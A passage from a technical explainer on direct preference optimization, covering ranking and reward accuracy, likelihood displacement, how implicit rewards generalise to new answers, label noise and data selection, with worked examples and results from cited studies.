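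The lower end of that range is more credible than the upper end. The calculation treats four agreeing votes as 99.9% agreement, which is generous to the ideal model. The result without length normalisation is also puzzling. Zephyr's lowest ideal accuracy is 90%, and under the formula the lowest accuracy must occur at the largest beta tried, 10, where the formula can add at most 0.7 nats to g_ref. The supervised model ranked 41.5% of the pairs correctly, so it would have to misorder nearly half of all pairs by less than 0.7 nats, which is hard to believe for whole answers. Differences that small are plausible with length normalisation, which gives a shortfall of 19 to 44 points.

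### Which pairs flip during training

We can't tell from released models alone whether DPO failed to reorder the pairs it trained on or only failed on new ones. To find out, Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data, with three random seeds for each model. They tracked 1,000 training pairs and sorted them by whether the reference model ranked them correctly and whether the model in training did.

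For Pythia-2.8B, the validation loss reached its minimum before 10% of the misordered pairs had flipped. Meanwhile, the margins kept growing, including for pairs that stayed in the wrong order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only after the validation loss had been rising for a long time. A developer who stopped at the best validation loss would therefore have kept a model with larger margins and nearly the same ordering as before.

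The first theorem explains this result, which can't be due to poor generalisation because these were training pairs. At the lowest validation loss, most of the pairs that the trained model ranked correctly were ones the reference model had already ranked correctly. The hardest pairs to flip were also much longer than the easy ones, as expected when the reference model's lead is a sum over tokens.

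The result concerns ranking accuracy and has little bearing on reward accuracy. If a pair's margin rises from 0 to 1.5, it has moved in the direction that DPO trains, and reward accuracy rightly counts it as correct. When a developer reports a large margin beside a low "accuracy", the first thing to check is which accuracy they mean. A low ranking accuracy may mean only that the reference model strongly favoured the rejected answers. Reward accuracy near chance on held-out pairs needs another explanation, because the trained model starts out identical to the reference model, so neither answer starts with a higher reward.

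### Changing the weight of the reference model

If the reference model's mistakes are so persistent, an obvious response is to reduce its influence. Chen, Malladi and colleagues multiplied the reference term by a number, here called k:

L_k = −log σ( β × (g − k × g_ref) )

Ordinary DPO has k = 1, and k = 0 removes the reference model. For the worked pair at a beta of 0.1:

| k | Margin inside the loss at the start | Starting weight | Loss at which the order flips |
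|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.018 |

Reducing k helps twice, since the pair starts with more weight and flips at a higher loss.

Kyunghyun Cho, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, analyses the same change in his blog post *Continued musing on DPO* and gives a reason for tuning k separately from beta. Two reference models can rank every pair identically and still differ in how extreme their probabilities are. Only the ranking should matter, but ordinary DPO has no setting that removes this difference.

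To simplify the analysis, Cho replaces the logistic loss with a hinge loss, max(0, k × g_ref − g), which at k = 1 is the margin-ranking loss that Yang and colleagues derived for very large betas. When training starts from the reference model, g equals g_ref. If k is above 1, the loss is positive only for pairs that the reference model ranks correctly, so training increases g on those pairs and does not target the mistakes. If k is zero, training targets only the mistakes. If k is 1, the loss is zero for every pair, so training does not change the model.

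The original DPO loss starts at 0.69, not very close to zero as Cho says. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, so ordinary DPO trains on misordered pairs from the first step. The hinge loss correctly predicts which pairs gain weight when k moves away from 1, but it exaggerates the effect. At k = 2, the worked pair still has a weight of 0.12, while its mirror image, a pair that the reference model ranks correctly by 20 nats, has 0.88.

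*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the idea pair by pair. Its method, HyPO, keeps the ordinary DPO loss where the reference model ranks the answers correctly and removes the reference term where it doesn't. The worked pair would start with a weight of 0.88 instead of 0.5. The paper uses "premature satisfaction" to describe a pair's weight fading while the model still favours the rejected answer. It is less clear whether this change produces better text, since Yang and colleagues' ablation with a similar replacement had a much lower win rate than their full method.

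### Win rate rises and then falls

A model could rank every pair correctly and still write badly. Chen, Malladi and colleagues therefore compared ranking accuracy with win rate during a single pass of DPO on Pythia-2.8B. At each checkpoint, the model answered 500 prompts from the training data, and GPT-4 judged its answers against the reference model's. They also measured how far the model's parameters had moved from their starting values.

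Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Training and test loss were both still falling at that point, so a developer watching for ordinary overfitting would have seen no warning.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine values of k from 0 to 2, training each model for five passes. Accuracy and win rate moved together when k was 1.25 or higher, where the reference model has the most influence. They speculate that once a model has moved far from the reference model, widening the margin damages the writing ability it acquired in pre-training. Meng and colleagues' experiments with SimPO's target margin fit this account, because accuracy on held-out pairs also rose while the win rate eventually fell. But neither experiment isolates the cause, and the win-rate comparison used one small model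 on one dataset.

Partly for this reason, Chen, Malladi and colleagues explicitly don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. They use it to study what training does. A good answer in unusual wording can have a lower probability than a bad answer made of stock phrases, and a correct ranking gives no information about the many other texts the model might write. They measure it anyway because the hope of raising it motivated many of these algorithms, and because a model generates from its own probabilities, not from their ratio to a reference model's. When a developer wants to use a DPO model to score answers, however, the implicit reward is the theoretically correct score, so reward accuracy is the relevant measure. AMaPO's tests measured ranking accuracy, so this caveat applies to its results as well.

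### How the chosen answer can become less likely

Neither accuracy reveals whether training has made the chosen answer more probable. Return to the worked pair, and suppose that the reference model's log-probabilities are −80 for the chosen answer and −60 for the rejected one. Two very different runs could produce the margin of 1.5:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Implicit rewards | Margin |
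|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −80 | −60 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Run A | −70 | −65 | +1.0 and −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Run B | −90 | −85 | −1.0 and −2.5 | 1.5 |

The loss is 0.20 in both runs because it depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' log-ratios. In run B, the chosen answer has become about 22,000 times less likely, and the margin is positive only because the rejected answer's probability has fallen by an even larger factor.

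Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement: the loss falls, but so does the average log-probability of the chosen answers. It may seem odd that a method which pushes the chosen answer up can drive it down. The reason is that the two answers share the same parameters. Let u be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability with respect to the parameters, and v the gradient for the rejected answer. A small step of plain gradient descent on one pair moves the parameters in the direction u − v, which changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

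chosen answer: u·u − u·v

rejected answer: u·v − v·v

gap between them: (u − v)·(u − v)

The change in the gap is a squared length, so the gap never shrinks. The change in the chosen answer is negative whenever u·v is larger than u·u. If u·u is 4, u·v is 6 and v·v is 16, the chosen answer falls by 2 units, the rejected answer falls by 10 and the gap widens by 8. The chosen answer falls when the two answers are similar enough in the model that lowering the rejected one also lowers the chosen one by more than training raises it directly.

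Razin and colleagues turned this into a score that a developer can compute before training. A network represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding. Write H_c for the sum of these embeddings over the chosen answer and H_r for the sum over the rejected one. Their centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = H_c·H_r − H_c·H_c

The CHES score has the same form as the chosen answer's change above, with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts a fall in the chosen answer's probability. To test this, they sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained a separate model on each of five groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring group it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a predictor, did not identify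 the harmful pairs.

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives an earlier explanation that focuses more on the rejected answer's probability. As that probability approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to it grows without limit, while the derivative for the chosen answer vanishes. This overstates the imbalance. The two derivatives are always the same size when taken with respect to log-probabilities, so the parameter updates don't grow without limit. The paper's small simulation, with four prompts and ten possible answers, is more informative. The chosen answers' probability rose at first and then declined, and answers that appeared in no pair gained the probability that the others lost. The effect was milder when the model was already likely to write both answers in a pair.

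*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also shows the log-probabilities of both answers falling in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model while the gap between them widens. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists about a dozen papers that report the effect and describes the theory as still incomplete. Researchers don't always use the term "likelihood displacement" consistently, though. *ACPO* (2026) applies it to a vision-language model whose average chosen reward fell to about +2 late in DPO training while the rejected reward reached −25. The average chosen reward is still above zero, so the run doesn't meet Razin and colleagues' definition.

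### Where the lost probability goes

When both answers in a pair lose probability, other answers must gain it, and the harm depends on which ones. If probability moves from the chosen answer to a paraphrase of it, there is no harm. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves a model's general ability to follow instructions, which suggests that displacement is usually benign in that setting.

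They also found cases where it wasn't. They trained models to answer a single prompt with one word, preferring one word over another:

| Model | Preferred over | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", among others |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", among others |

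The figures show the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts. In the first row, the model gave the same answer with different capitals or spacing, which is harmless. In the second, training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" made it more likely to agree. Each word has its own vector in the model's last layer, and training makes a word more likely if its vector points in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Subtracting two similar vectors removes much of what they share, so what remains may have little to do with refusing.

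The same thing happened with whole answers. Razin and colleagues trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores made refusals more frequent than before training. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

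A supervised loss appears to keep the likelihood of chosen answers stable. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* adds this loss to length-normalised DPO. The average chosen reward stayed between −0.07 and +0.05, while the rejected reward fell to −14.2, so nearly all of the margin came from making rejected answers less likely.

Displacement can do the most harm on tasks with few acceptable answers. A calculation has only one right result, so most of the probability taken from a correct solution can only go to wrong ones, whereas a request for advice has many good replies. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several earlier studies found worse performance in mathematics and reasoning after DPO, and suggests displacement as a reason.

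### Choosing a checkpoint in a tool-calling study

An agent that operates software is in a similar position, since only one or two actions may be right at a given step. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, trained such an agent and compared the logged metrics with its actual performance. The agent, Qwen3.5-9B, worked through 375 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop, a telephone company and a bank.

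Tang built 161 preference pairs from the agent's own attempts. Where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task diverged, the successful attempt's next action became the chosen answer and the failed attempt's became the rejected one. Tang then trained 16 versions with different betas, learning rates and numbers of steps, and ran them on the tasks. The paper gives the metrics for three:

| Beta | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Margin | Accuracy | Performance on the tasks |
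|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Highest average score |
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe losses in airline and retail |

A developer who chose by margin or accuracy would have picked the third version, which was one of the failures. The sign of the average chosen reward separated the good version from the two bad ones, and Tang concludes that it was a better guide than margin or accuracy across the 16 versions. This is plausible because the chosen actions came from successful attempts, so a negative chosen reward means that training has made the agent less likely to repeat behaviour that worked. Subtracting the margin from the chosen reward gives average rejected rewards of about −2.8, −4.2 and −6.2, which shows that nearly all the change was in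 the rewards for rejected actions.

However, the evidence is thin. Even if the accuracies covered all 161 pairs, the difference between 91% and 94% would be about five pairs, so accuracy could hardly have separated the three versions. The best version also had the fewest steps and the smallest margin, so choosing the version with the smallest margin would have selected it too. The chosen reward may therefore reflect how far training had gone rather than displacement in particular. In the best version it averaged only +0.03, so many chosen actions could still have lost probability.

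The selected version raised the average score only slightly, from 0.338 to 0.355, and Tang evaluated it on the same tasks that supplied the training pairs. Choosing the best of 16 versions on those tasks also makes the gain look larger than it would on new ones. Tang used only one model and reported no error bars.

Checking whether the average chosen reward is negative requires no extra logging, because TRL already reports it beside the margin. The check is most useful when the chosen answer is nearly the only right one. In open-ended conversation, a negative value may be harmless, and the developer has to read the trained model's outputs to find out.

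## Why margins learned in training fail on new pairs

Each training step also changes the model's scores for answers outside the training set, and these side effects determine whether a margin learned on one pair carries over to another. In the discussion of likelihood displacement, u and v were the gradients of the log-probabilities of a chosen and a rejected answer. Write G = u − v for a training pair and G′ for the same difference on a held-out pair. A small step of plain gradient descent on the training pair changes the two log-ratio gaps in proportion to

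training pair: G·G

held-out pair: G·G′

The training pair's gap never shrinks, but G·G′ can have either sign. Suppose a model has only two parameters and the training pair has G = (2, 1):

| Pair | G or G′ | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training pair | (2, 1) | +5 |
| Held-out pair A | (1, 1) | +3 |
| Held-out pair B | (1, −2) | 0 |
| Held-out pair C | (−1, 1) | −1 |

The step moves pair A in the right direction, leaves pair B where it was and moves pair C in the wrong direction. Large margins on training pairs predict the order of new pairs only if training as a whole affects most new pairs the way this step affects pair A. Several things can prevent this, and wrong labels can hide it when it does happen.

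| Cause | Test | Result that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising a few pairs | Train on more pairs from the same source | Held-out accuracy rises while training accuracy stays near 100% |
| Relying on surface cues | Reword the held-out answers, or equalise their lengths | Accuracy falls although the better answer is still better |
| A shift between training and test data | Test on pairs from the training source and on pairs from elsewhere | Accuracy is high on the training source and low elsewhere |
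| Noisy or contested labels | Ask several new raters to judge the held-out pairs | Accuracy is much higher where the raters agree |

### Memorising a small training set

A model with enough free parameters can give every training pair a positive margin whatever the labels are. A linear classifier can do this if the pairs' feature vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as pairs. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, the classifier would still reach 100% training accuracy and its margins would keep growing, but its held-out accuracy would be 50%.

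As a control, a developer can shuffle the preference labels at random and train once more with the same settings. If the training margins grow about as large as they did with the real labels, their size is no evidence that the model has learned a preference.

Learning theory gives a limit on how far training accuracy can mislead. Take H possible models, chosen before anyone sees the data, and n independent training pairs. With 95% probability, no model's training accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by more than

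√( (ln H + ln 20) / (2n) )

For a single model and 1,000 pairs, the limit is 3.9 percentage points. But an adapter with 10 million 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 160 million possible settings, which raises the limit to about 23,500 percentage points. This limit is useless because two accuracies can't differ by more than 100 points. A guarantee for real models therefore needs assumptions about the data or about how training proceeds.

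Im and Li's *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2025) proves that the implicit reward can generalise well to unseen prompts if the answers are the same in training and testing, according to Razin, Lin and colleagues in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). Razin and colleagues prove a negative result for new answers under similar conditions. They assume that every training answer is a single token, that the model's internal representations stay fixed during training, and that the model can rank all the training pairs correctly.

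Under these conditions a few lines of algebra are enough to see why both results hold. The model represents a prompt x as a vector h_x, and each token a has an output vector U_a. The difference between the log-probabilities of tokens a and b is (U_a − U_b)·h_x, because the normalising term cancels. A training step that prefers a to b adds c × h_x to U_a and subtracts the same amount from U_b, where c is a positive number. It leaves the vectors of all other tokens alone. The resulting changes in the log-ratio gap are

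same two answers, new prompt z: 2c × (h_x·h_z)

two answers that never appear in training: 0

The gap on the new prompt widens if the model represents the two prompts similarly, as it often will. The gap between new answers stays at zero, however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues report this as an accuracy of exactly 50% because they count a tie as half a success. TRL counts only pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher reward, so it would log 0%.

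The theorem explains why a model might fail to rank new answers, but not why it would produce large margins on them, since every held-out margin in the theorem is zero. Real answers are longer and share many tokens with the training answers, which makes large errors possible.

### Reliance on particular words

Researchers noticed the weakness before they could explain it. In 2024, Lin, Seto and colleagues reported in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization* that implicit rewards rank unseen answers less accurately than dedicated reward models do, especially on data unlike the training set. A dedicated reward model adds one linear layer to a language model and computes the reward as q·h, where h is the language model's representation of the prompt and answer together and q is a learned vector.

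The two kinds of reward model can share the same starting model, pairs and loss, so the difference in accuracy is surprising. Razin and colleagues trace it to how each training step changes the rewards of other answers. In a dedicated model with fixed representations, a step moves q towards the chosen answer's representation and away from the rejected one's. Any new answer with a representation similar to the chosen answer's gains reward, even if it uses entirely different words.

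For an implicit reward, the effect also depends on the exact tokens. When a step trains on a token in a chosen answer, its effect on a token in a new answer is proportional to the similarity of the two contexts multiplied by

ρ = same − P₁ − P₂ + overlap

"Same" is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. P₁ is the probability of the new token in the training context, and P₂ is the probability of the training token in the new context. The overlap multiplies each token's probabilities in the two contexts and sums the products over the vocabulary.

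Suppose the model gives "Yes" and "Certainly" a probability of 50% each in both contexts, and the chosen answer contains "Yes". For a new answer with "Yes", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +0.5. For a new answer with "Certainly", ρ is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5. Although the two words mean the same thing, their probabilities sum to 1, so training that raises the probability of one lowers the probability of the other.

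Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen answers that agreed and four rejected answers that disagreed, then trained dedicated and implicit reward models from four small language models, with three random seeds each. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly on training prompts and new ones. On paraphrased answers, the dedicated models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to 2.2% on training prompts and 1.9% on new prompts.

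An accuracy of 2% is far below chance, so training pushed the implicit rewards for the paraphrases in the wrong direction, as a negative ρ predicts. However, the test is deliberately extreme. The whole training set contains only eight answers, so a model can fit it without learning anything beyond those eight strings.

In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues trained six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback's general conversations or RewardMATH, a set of mathematical problems. To test new wording for UltraFeedback, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French or Spanish. For RewardMATH, they used the mathematics pairs in RewardBench. The margin columns give the average absolute margin divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

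| Training data | Test data | Accuracy, dedicated | Accuracy, implicit | Margin, dedicated | Margin, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| UltraFeedback | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% | 1.67 | 1.04 |
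| RewardMATH | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The accuracy of the implicit rewards trained on mathematics fell from 97.2% to 51.5% when the wording changed, while their absolute margin fell by only a quarter. The model still separated the two answers, but the sign of the margin was close to random. Because the absolute margin ignores the sign, the signed average usually recorded in a training log might have been close to zero in this test. An absolute margin of 1.04 is also not large on this scale, since two independent draws from a normal distribution differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average.

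The implicit rewards trained on UltraFeedback had their smallest margin on new subjects, where their accuracy was highest. The dedicated models did worse than the implicit rewards there, so the implicit reward isn't weaker under every kind of shift. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this exception to future work.

RewardMATH and RewardBench may differ in more than wording, so comparing them isolates the effect of wording less well than the paraphrase test does. But the lower accuracy on UltraFeedback's own test set fits the token explanation, because new answers from the same source still use different words from the training answers.

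Razin and colleagues also prove that a DPO model can learn to recognise correct answers without first learning to write them. This counts against a rival explanation, that the model must learn to write them first because it both scores and writes answers, and writing is often harder. In their proof, an implicit reward can separate all correct answers from all incorrect ones by a margin δ while the total probability of writing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With a margin of 1 and a beta of 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model would write a correct answer once in 10²⁰ attempts, the trained model would still need at least 4.5 × 10¹⁵ attempts on average.

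In one experiment, researchers trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the dedicated model's 98.0%, yet the model never wrote a correct route. The DPO margin clearly generalised here, which fits the token explanation. Every answer is an ordering of labelled points, so new answers use tokens the model saw in training.

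### When the test rewards a different preference

A model can learn one preference well and still fail a test of another. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the best answer depends on what the user asked for. Seven language models wrote four answers to each original prompt in contrasting styles, such as terse and formal or casual and detailed. For each answer, models then wrote a new prompt that made it the most suitable of the four. In a set explaining armed robbery, a short legal definition suits someone drafting court documents, and a long, chatty explanation suits a workshop for teenagers.

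Each answer is therefore chosen under one prompt and rejected under the other three. A scorer that ignored the prompt would rank any two answers the same way under both of their prompts. It would be right under one prompt and wrong under the other, so its overall accuracy would be exactly 50%.

| Model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Dedicated | 70.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Dedicated | 68.0% |
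| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Dedicated | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4% |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | Implicit | 54.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Dedicated | 50.0% |

These figures are reward accuracies because the implicit rewards include the reference model. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four answers, so 55% is too far above chance to be sampling error. The DPO models' rankings were also fairly stable. They ordered the four answers identically under three phrasings of the same request in 56% to 59% of cases, about as often as the top-scoring Skywork model did. Their main problem was therefore that they preferred the wrong answers even when the request was rephrased.

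The 13- to 15-point gap between Tulu's DPO model and the two Skywork models can't all come from using an implicit reward. The Skywork models had different training data, and one started from Qwen3 instead of Llama 3.1. The dedicated Tulu model is a closer comparison because it has the same backbone as the DPO model. It leads by 7.3 points, but this comparison doesn't hold the training data fixed either. The Llama-based Skywork model beat the dedicated Tulu model by 5.3 points, and the dedicated RM-Mistral-7B scored exactly at chance, so how a reward model was trained matters as much as its type.

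Answer length may also contribute. Terse answers in the benchmark average 528 tokens and verbose ones 1,117. An implicit reward sums log-ratios over every token, while a dedicated reward model computes one number from the representation of the whole answer.

*zephyr-7b-beta* provides the best evidence of a shift. The model ranked 78.1% of its own evaluation pairs correctly, according to its published log, but 54.5% on RMGAP. It was trained to prefer answers that GPT-4 rated better overall, whereas RMGAP's four answers are all meant to be good and differ in style. A developer who tested the model only on RMGAP could wrongly conclude that it had learned nothing.

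### A legal study in which DPO generalised

DPO can also substantially raise accuracy on unseen pairs. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained Ministral-8B to prefer answers supported by a supplied text, and to prefer a refusal when the text doesn't contain the answer. Of the 2,540 training pairs, 1,600 came from ContextualJudgeBench, a general benchmark for the same skill, and 940 came from questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria.

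| Test | Held-out pairs | Before training | Supervised training | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextualJudgeBench | 373 | 56.8% | 60.3% | 72.7% |
| Victorian criminal law | 156 | 56.4% | 58.3% | 91.7% |

Training with three random seeds gave 72.7%, 71.6% and 71.9% on the general test, so the gain of about 15 points doesn't depend on the seed. Supervised training on the chosen answers alone, with the same data and settings, produced a much smaller gain, so most of the improvement came from contrasting the chosen and rejected answers.

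These are ranking accuracies, since Franzone and colleagues score answers without a reference model. On the legal test, they divide the scores by length. In the released chat models that Chen, Malladi and colleagues studied, DPO changed ranking accuracy by no more than 1.4 points. In the legal study, what the model learned matched what the tests measured much more closely.

Four language models wrote all the original legal answers, and a fifth judged them. A fixed rule then turned the judgements into pairs. When the text contained the answer, an attempt ranked above a refusal, and attempts were then ranked by support from the text, correctness and completeness. When the text lacked the answer, a refusal ranked higher. Franzone and colleagues put all pairs about the same question on one side of the split, so no question appeared in both training and test. But both sides shared the same book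 of law, the same answer-writing models and the same rule.

Refusals in the legal pairs also averaged only 11 or 12 tokens, while the answers paired with them averaged 94 to 104. Franzone and colleagues therefore had an untrained copy of Ministral-8B rewrite the short responses to make them longer, in both the training and the test pairs. The table shows Ministral-8B's accuracy on 280 rewritten development and test pairs after training on different data.

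| Training pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Original legal pairs | 61.9% |
| General pairs | 67.6% |
| General and original legal pairs | 66.0% |
| Rewritten legal pairs | 81.8% |
| General and rewritten legal pairs | 84.9% |

Rewriting the training pairs added about 20 points. Franzone and colleagues attribute this to removing the difference in length, so that the model had to learn which answers the text supported. Their rewriting prompts suggest another possibility. For questions the text could answer, they created the rejected answer by telling the rewriting model to ignore the text and answer confidently from general knowledge. For unanswerable questions, they created the chosen answer by asking for a professional refusal of two or three sentences that explained what was missing.

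The training and test pairs used the same rewriting prompts. These prompts apply to kinds of pair that make up 746 of the 940 training pairs and 140 of the 156 test pairs. A model could therefore score well partly by recognising the style of the rewritten answers. One could test this by having a different model rewrite the test answers from different prompts. If accuracy stayed near 90%, the style of the rewriting would matter little.

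The general test is better evidence because its pairs weren't rewritten. It shows that the model had learned when to refuse but was still biased towards short answers. The model improved most at preferring a refusal when the text lacked the answer, where accuracy rose from 30% to 78%. In question answering, accuracy on pairs that differ in completeness rose only from 28% to 50%. Franzone and colleagues reviewed 40 of the model's remaining errors on the general test and found that in 55% of them the model preferred a shorter, less complete answer.

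Training settings mattered less than the data. Accuracy on the general test stayed between 70.1% and 73.7% when beta varied from 0.01 to 0.2, a range narrower than the 95% confidence interval of a single run. Franzone and colleagues compared these settings on the test pairs, so the reported accuracy may be slightly too high.

Some of what the model learned carried over to American law. On 500 yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, its accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, the model answered "Yes" almost every time. Afterwards, it correctly answered 60.7% of the questions whose answer was yes and 74.2% of those whose answer was no. Two Qwen models trained in a similar way improved by less than 3 points on the same questions, so the transfer depended heavily on the starting model.

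Reliable labels probably helped too. When three other language models rejudged the legal answers, 94.9% of the test labels kept their direction, and only 1.2% of labels across the whole dataset reversed. The four judges could share the same mistakes, and Franzone and colleagues say checks by legal experts are still needed.

### How wrong labels limit accuracy

If 25% of test labels are flipped at random, a model that ranks every pair correctly will disagree with a quarter of the labels and score 75%. More generally, if a is the model's true accuracy and e is the share of flipped labels,

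measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

| True accuracy | No flips | 10% flipped | 25% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| 80% | 80% | 74% | 65% | 53% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Random flips pull measured accuracy towards 50% but never past it. A model that scores 65% when a quarter of the labels are flipped may really be right 80% of the time. Noise alone can explain a score near chance only if almost half the labels are flipped, since a perfect model would score 55% with 45% of them flipped. Flips also shrink the average margin. If a perfect model has a margin of 4 on every pair, flipping a quarter of the labels lowers the average to 2.

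Disagreement between raters similarly limits held-out accuracy, even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 95% of raters prefer the same response on half the pairs, 60% do on the rest, and each label records the choice of one randomly chosen rater. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would then average 77.5% accuracy. But if the raters made a systematic error on both the training and test pairs, such as favouring long answers regardless of quality, a model could score well by copying it.

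If fewer than half the training labels are randomly flipped, the flips don't reverse what an ideal model would learn, because most labels still favour the right response. But they slow learning. A 25% flip rate halves the average signal in each label, so estimating a weak preference with the same relative precision takes about four times as many pairs.

An obvious remedy is to find the flipped labels and correct them. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit on how well anyone can do this with one label per pair. Even a judge who knew the true margin m of a pair, and who thought a flip as likely as not, would misjudge whether the label was flipped with probability

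1 / (1 + e^|m|)

When 75% of raters prefer one answer, the true margin is 1.1 and the error rate is 25%. A label for the less popular answer could be a flipped label or the real preference of the other quarter. When 99% of raters agree, the error rate falls to 1%. To find every flipped label in a large dataset of n pairs, the margins have to grow with log n. For 10,000 pairs, log n is 9.2, and a margin of that size means that about one rater in 10,000 disagrees. Few real preferences are that clear, so getting a second opinion on each doubtful pair is likely to help more than a better algorithm.

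Luo and colleagues aim for less than perfect recovery. Their method gives each pair a reliability weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the recorded label, 0.5 makes the pair uninformative and 0 reverses the label. A penalty keeps the weight at 1 when the model's preference matches the label or opposes it only mildly. Training alternates between updating these weights and updating the model.

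In their language-model experiments, Luo and colleagues flipped 10% to 30% of the labels and found that the method's win rate didn't fall as the share of flips rose. It was also higher than the win rate of ordinary DPO trained without the added flips. This suggests the method does more than undo the flips, perhaps because the original labels already contained errors. These win rates don't establish how the method affects the ranking of held-out pairs.

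The method also uses the model's own predictions to identify labels that may be wrong. The proof that it recovers the right preferences assumes a linear model whose first fit already points in the correct direction. If a language model had learned to prefer short answers, the method might reverse correct labels on pairs where the longer answer was better, which would strengthen the bias.

### Removing the hardest pairs

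Some pairs are hard for nearly every model. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained each of four models on ten different subsets of the data and recorded when each of 300 held-out pairs reached a margin of 0.4 and stayed above it. The pairs reached the threshold in much the same order in every run, so a pair's difficulty isn't specific to one training run.

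Recording how long each pair takes to learn would require a lot of compute for a whole dataset, so Gao and colleagues used held-out loss instead. They split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half, then repeated the process three times and averaged the losses. For each model, a pair's average loss had a rank correlation of about 0.93 with the average time the pair took to learn.

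A pair has a high loss under this procedure when training on other pairs gives it a small or negative margin. This means its gradient, as described at the start of this section, has a weak or negative overlap with the gradients of the other pairs. A model may be able to fit such a pair only by learning something specific to it, which may not help with new pairs and could lower the margins on some of them.

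Gao and colleagues found that training on only the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs raised the win rate for all four models on both datasets they tried. Hard pairs still did harm when the researchers changed the learning rate or mixed easy and hard pairs throughout training. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help either, so they concluded that wrong labels weren't the main cause of the harm.

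The flipping test can't rule out errors in a large minority of the labels on the hard pairs. If 30% of those labels are wrong, flipping every label corrects that 30% but makes the other 70% wrong. Flipping them all can help only if more than half were wrong to begin with. The test also can't rule out contested pairs, for which neither order is clearly right. Having new raters judge a sample of the hard pairs would be more informative.

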